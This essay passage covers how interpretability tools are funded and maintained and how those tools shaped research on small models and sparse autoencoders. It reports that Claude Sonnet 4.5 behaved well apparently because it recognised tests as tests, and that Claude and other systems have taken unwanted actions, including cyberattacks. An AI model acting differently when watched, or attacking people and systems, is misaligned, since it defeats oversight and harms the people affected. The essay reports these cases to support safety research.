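Work for a laboratory can bring in money for one task without paying for general upkeep. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, sought a grant to create and label 40 million feature pages for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. All of the money would go on computing, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Lin at first left details out of the application in case Google DeepMind objected, then added them when a funder asked for more openness.

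Decode also depends on a few specialists. Nanda asked David Chanin to apply for funding to help replace the expertise Decode lost when its main researcher, Curt Tigges, left (Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*). Nanda's list of grants on Manifund includes $6,800 for this.

| Project | Funding | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | $13,000 for two months in 2025 | The maintainer's pay once the grant ends |
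| NDIF | $9 million, May 2024 to April 2028 | Staff and services after 2028 |
| Neuronpedia | $250,000 sought for one year; several later donors | Server bills between grants |
| SAELens and other Decode projects | $6,800 in one grant | Research expertise held by one or two people |
| ARENA | About $318,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025 | Dependence on one large funder |

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, documented its ARENA grants under the title *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024, 2025).

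Libraries such as baukit, nnterp and TDHook each began as one researcher's project. They cost little to run because they don't host anything, but users may have to repair the code themselves if the author moves on. A change in the underlying software can quickly make such repairs necessary, as happened with Lucid, the abandoned library for visualising image networks.

### Costs that return every year

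Even a well-written library needs more work to support new model architectures. TransformerBridge has reduced this work, but somebody still has to write and test each adapter. Updates to other software can also break unchanged code, as the change to layer outputs in transformers 4.54 did.

GPU bills matter most to the hosted services. In 2024, Lin could run GPT-2 small on ordinary processors, but the larger GPT-2 XL required GPUs that he considered expensive. Neuronpedia now runs experiments on models with tens of billions of parameters. Users of a library like TransformerLens pay most of the GPU costs themselves, although its developers need GPUs to test large models.

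Supporting users takes time, as does preparing code for release. Meyer answered questions on Slack and interviewed about a dozen users in his first weeks. Larson invites users to book calls with him and planned a permanent survey. Lin's team put most major new features on hold for about two months before releasing Neuronpedia's code.

Teaching material also goes out of date. McDougall avoids topics that researchers have stopped working on, so ARENA's exercises need regular replacement. In 2026, ARENA added exercises on linear probes and attribution graphs and a chapter on alignment science, and it hoped to hire a full-time content developer.

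### What coding agents change

Developers now write documentation for AI agents as well as people. NDIF offers nnsight instructions that users can install in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Up-to-date instructions should keep agents from copying outdated code, such as the old `.output[0]` indexing, and reduce the number of questions developers get.

Coding agents can also build new features. In March 2025, Lin reported that Claude Code had made a small steering app from Neuronpedia's components after one prompt and no corrections. He added instructions for agents to the repository and encouraged contributors to use them. Agents could ease the shortage of engineers that had limited Neuronpedia's collaborations.

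TransformerLens, with its Claude-drafted adapters, has gone furthest of the projects described here in using AI to write code. Larson designed his drafting tool to work from only the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and he hopes to eventually automate the whole process. None of these projects seems to have published an estimate of how much of its code AI wrote.

The drafts still need careful review, because an adapter can be wrong even when the model's output is right. Hugging Face's code does the computation, so a hook point that reads the wrong value may leave the output unchanged. For a GPT-2 layer, a reviewer can check that the recorded values add up:

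$$\text{stream leaving} - \text{stream entering} = \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

If one entry of the stream rises from 1.0 to 1.9 and the attention block adds 0.3, the MLP's hook point must return 0.6. Apart from rounding, any other value means at least one hook point is in the wrong place. Some architectures rescale a block's output before adding it to the stream, so the reviewer must know which value the hook point should return. An agent can write and run this test, but if it has misunderstood the architecture, it may make the same mistake in both the adapter and the test.

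Faster drafting therefore moves much of the work to reviewers. TransformerLens already lists far more models as supported than it has verified. Agents can run more of the verification checks, but the project still needs GPUs for the large models and a maintainer who can judge the results.

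## How the tools have influenced what is studied

Maintainers may influence what other people study when they decide which models, components and methods to support. The argument is that shared tools shift research towards the experiments they make easier. This claim is stronger than saying that researchers use what exists, because it implies that they would have studied something else if the tools had been different. Suppose 60 of 100 papers study a model that the main library supports. If 55 of those 60 would have studied that model anyway, the library shifted only five papers.

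### A survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed which models interpretability researchers study. They started with the 411 works cited in the primer by Ferrando and colleagues and removed surveys, library reports, work from before 2019, and papers that used only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

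Among papers published since February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama models, 60.6% studied no model that reached 40%. The median model that researchers studied was also smaller than the median open model released, which was 2.7 times as large in 2019 and 2020 and 10.3 times as large by 2024. The ratio ranged from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between, so it did not rise steadily.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers explain part of the gap. Their paper presents a service designed to remove those barriers, so they had a reason to favour this explanation. Their data can't confirm it, because they recorded which model each paper studied but not the software or hardware it used. A researcher may have chosen a small model because a library supported it, because it fitted on the only GPU available, or because it suited the question.

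Scarce computing probably explains much of this, since few university groups can load the largest open models. NDIF now offers free access to one of them, so a count of more recent papers would show whether access was the obstacle. But the 40% threshold would no longer work, because recent models with only a few billion parameters score well above it. The share of papers below it would fall even if nobody studied larger models. A new count should compare each paper's model with the best open model of the same year.

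### GPT-2 small and a list of problems

GPT-2 small became the standard subject for work on circuits, and resources for studying it accumulated. Nanda's demonstration notebook uses it, Wang and colleagues found their John and Mary circuit in it, and ARENA turned that circuit into an exercise. Neuronpedia began with GPT-2 small's neurons, and Bloom trained an early set of SAEs on the model. Each resource makes the next study of GPT-2 small easier, and newcomers can check new code against published results.

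Researchers also have good reasons to choose GPT-2 small that don't depend on the tools. It has 144 attention heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it runs on a laptop. It makes sense for a researcher who wants to understand a whole circuit to start with a model where that seems possible.

Comparing GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M helps separate these explanations. The two models are about the same size, TransformerLens supports both, and Pythia-160M comes with checkpoints and training data that GPT-2 lacks. If researchers cared only about size and library support, they should use the two about equally. A strong preference for GPT-2 small would suggest that they choose it because of its four-year head start and the lessons and results built around it.

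Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts he began in December 2022, recommends TransformerLens, a library he had written earlier that year, along with small language models he had trained for this kind of research. A beginner who picked a problem from the list therefore already had the software and often the model. This doesn't show that the tool shaped the list, however. Nanda built the library because he thought studying small models could answer important questions, and the same belief would have led him to a similar list.

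The series also includes problems on image models and reinforcement learning, which TransformerLens was not designed for. Comparing how many people worked on those problems with how many worked on the language model problems would roughly measure the library's effect, though language models were also becoming more popular for other reasons.

Some of the people who build the tools still help set the research agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes Nanda, Bloom and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI among its authors, alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

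### Sparse autoencoders and free dictionaries

Interest in SAEs grew before the large free dictionaries appeared. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential study of SAEs on a one-layer model, in October 2023. In early 2025, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described SAEs as the field's hot topic for the past year and a half, which also places the start of the surge in autumn 2023. Lin shifted Neuronpedia's focus from neurons to SAEs a few months after that start, when many researchers were already training SAEs, and Gemma Scope followed in August 2024.

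Free dictionaries may still have increased the number of papers that use SAEs. A simple count couldn't show this, because the whole field was growing. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says it went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The share of interpretability papers that use SAEs would be a better measure.

The dictionaries had a clearer effect on which models people studied. Few groups can afford to train a full set, so a researcher who wants features for every layer usually has to choose a model that already has one. *Beyond the Black Box* could study only the models and layers that already had dictionaries, and AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for two Gemma models.

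Several later tools also followed a method from Anthropic:

| Method | Published by Anthropic | Shared version for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | Gemma Scope, August 2024 |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | circuit-tracer on Neuronpedia, by June 2025 |
| HeadVis | May 2026 | Neuronpedia, June 2026 |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Neuronpedia, the same month |
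| J++ lens | October 2026 | Neuronpedia demo, released with the method |

The delay has shrunk partly because Anthropic itself now releases more of the material. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders already trained for open models, along with the training code. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did the same for the J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens. This lens groups activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices in a way that mostly discards the noisy clusters.

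All of these examples are tools made to share a known method, so they can't show how often tools follow methods. They suggest, however, that shared tools spread a laboratory's choices to people outside it. Those people have fewer models to choose from than the laboratory did. For example, Neuronpedia launched natural language autoencoders for one layer in each of two models.

### Whether poor tools made neurons look unreadable

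Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that weak tools helped push the field towards SAEs. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, researchers need something like an SAE to separate the concepts before they can study them.

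Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and took part in the early research, thinks he and others misread the evidence. Much of it came from Inception-V1, the image classifier used in the feature visualisation work described earlier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He concludes that the problem came from the design of that one network, and that weak tools made it look worse.

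He also reports a large change in results for language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. A neuron for the Titanic was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs.

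If Cammarata is right, poor tools and an unusual test model influenced several years of research. But he presents this as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on the cutoff below which he ignores activations and on what he counts as one job. The figures of 1.7% and 90% also come from different models and different standards, so the increase can't be credited to better tools alone. Applying both methods to both models would show how much the methods and the models each contributed. Neuronpedia's new neuron pages make such checks easier.

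### Architectures the libraries did not support

The survey of 184 papers excluded studies that used only non-transformer networks, so it can't show whether researchers neglected them. Complaints from TransformerLens users are more direct evidence. Meyer listed missing models among the most common complaints in 2024, and the developers of circuit-tracer later added nnsight so that people could study models that TransformerLens lacked. These users already had a model they wanted to study, but the library didn't support it.

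But determined researchers could still study recurrent networks with baukit and nnsight, which worked on any PyTorch network. Many also had good reason to ignore them, because the most capable language models were transformers. Some researchers build the tools they need, as the UK institute's team did when it wrote vLLM-Lens to study behaviour that appeared only in very large models. Lack of support probably matters most to students and small groups, who have the least time to write their own tools.

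### Google DeepMind's reassessment of SAEs

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done badly on a practical task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts.

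Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the new prompts when the team trained them on the SAEs' reconstructions, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information. The SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods on this kind of task.

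Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority because AxBench and other studies, as well as their own, had found SAEs weaker than simple alternatives. They did not consider their own result alone enough to change direction. They also speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. Shared tools had helped to produce this evidence. The team started from its own released dictionaries, and AxBench relied on Neuronpedia's labels. Free dictionaries made SAEs easier to test as well as to use.

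In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks compute and would instead work on safety problems where it could measure success. The team wrote that it would have made faster progress in 2024 if it had judged SAEs by practical tasks instead of by reconstruction and sparsity. Dictionary releases usually report those two measures, so they are the easiest to compare and improve, but they can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs tested on synthetic data explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

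The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the usual tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind now recommends trying prompts, probes and steering, none of which needs a released dictionary, before more complex methods.

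The team cited disappointing results and more capable models with more interesting behaviour, and did not mention a new shared tool. One critic, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, instead blamed the field's earlier direction on excessive admiration for a leading researcher. If the critic is right, this is another case of fashion coming before tools, but the critic gave no evidence that prestige mattered more than the results did.

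Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, which was consistent with the team's view that SAEs were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, makes the same distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. In the negative study, Smith and colleagues had recommended training an SAE on ordinary text first and then on some chat data. McDougall, who co-wrote both the study and Gemma Scope 2, used this approach for the new chat dictionaries.

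Outside researchers therefore received far more free SAEs after their makers had lost some enthusiasm for the method. Many people had not changed direction by then. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worked on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* page gives 100 to 200 for attempts to work out networks' mechanisms. The estimates are rough, and some researchers appear in both groups. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of reverse engineering, partly by arguing that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

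### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had focused on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these work together, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The reasons mostly concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Claude and other systems have also taken unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Tools played a part too. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving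 practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such methods.

Anthropic developed these methods itself, so the shared libraries can't have influenced the decision much. The open versions could still spread Anthropic's new priorities to outside researchers, as Gemma Scope did for SAEs.

### Comparisons that could separate tools from fashion

TransformerBridge offers a useful test, because its launch in April 2026 added many architectures at once. Someone could count papers on the newly supported architectures before and after the launch, and compare them with papers on architectures that the library already supported. Suppose the first group rose from 10 to 22 papers a quarter and the second from 50 to 60:

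$$\frac{22/10}{60/50} = \frac{2.2}{1.2} \approx 1.8$$

The first group reached 22 papers a quarter, about 1.8 times the 12 it would have reached if it had grown at the same rate as the second. Maintainers tend to add models that people already want to study, which would exaggerate the effect. This is less of a problem here because many architectures were added on one date, so the timing didn't depend on the popularity of any one of them.

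The layers that researchers choose could provide an even clearer test. The first Gemma Scope release covered only three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Papers that use its SAEs have to study those layers, but papers that only train probes can study any layer. If the probe papers also concentrate on those three, the release has probably influenced them, because neither compute limits nor the size of the model would favour exactly those layers.

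Coding agents will provide another test of the claim. They make it easy to write a tool for a single experiment, so a lack of library support should become less of an obstacle. If that was what held researchers back, they should start to study more models. If they continue to study the same few, the better explanation is that those models are easier to understand, cheaper to run or more fashionable.
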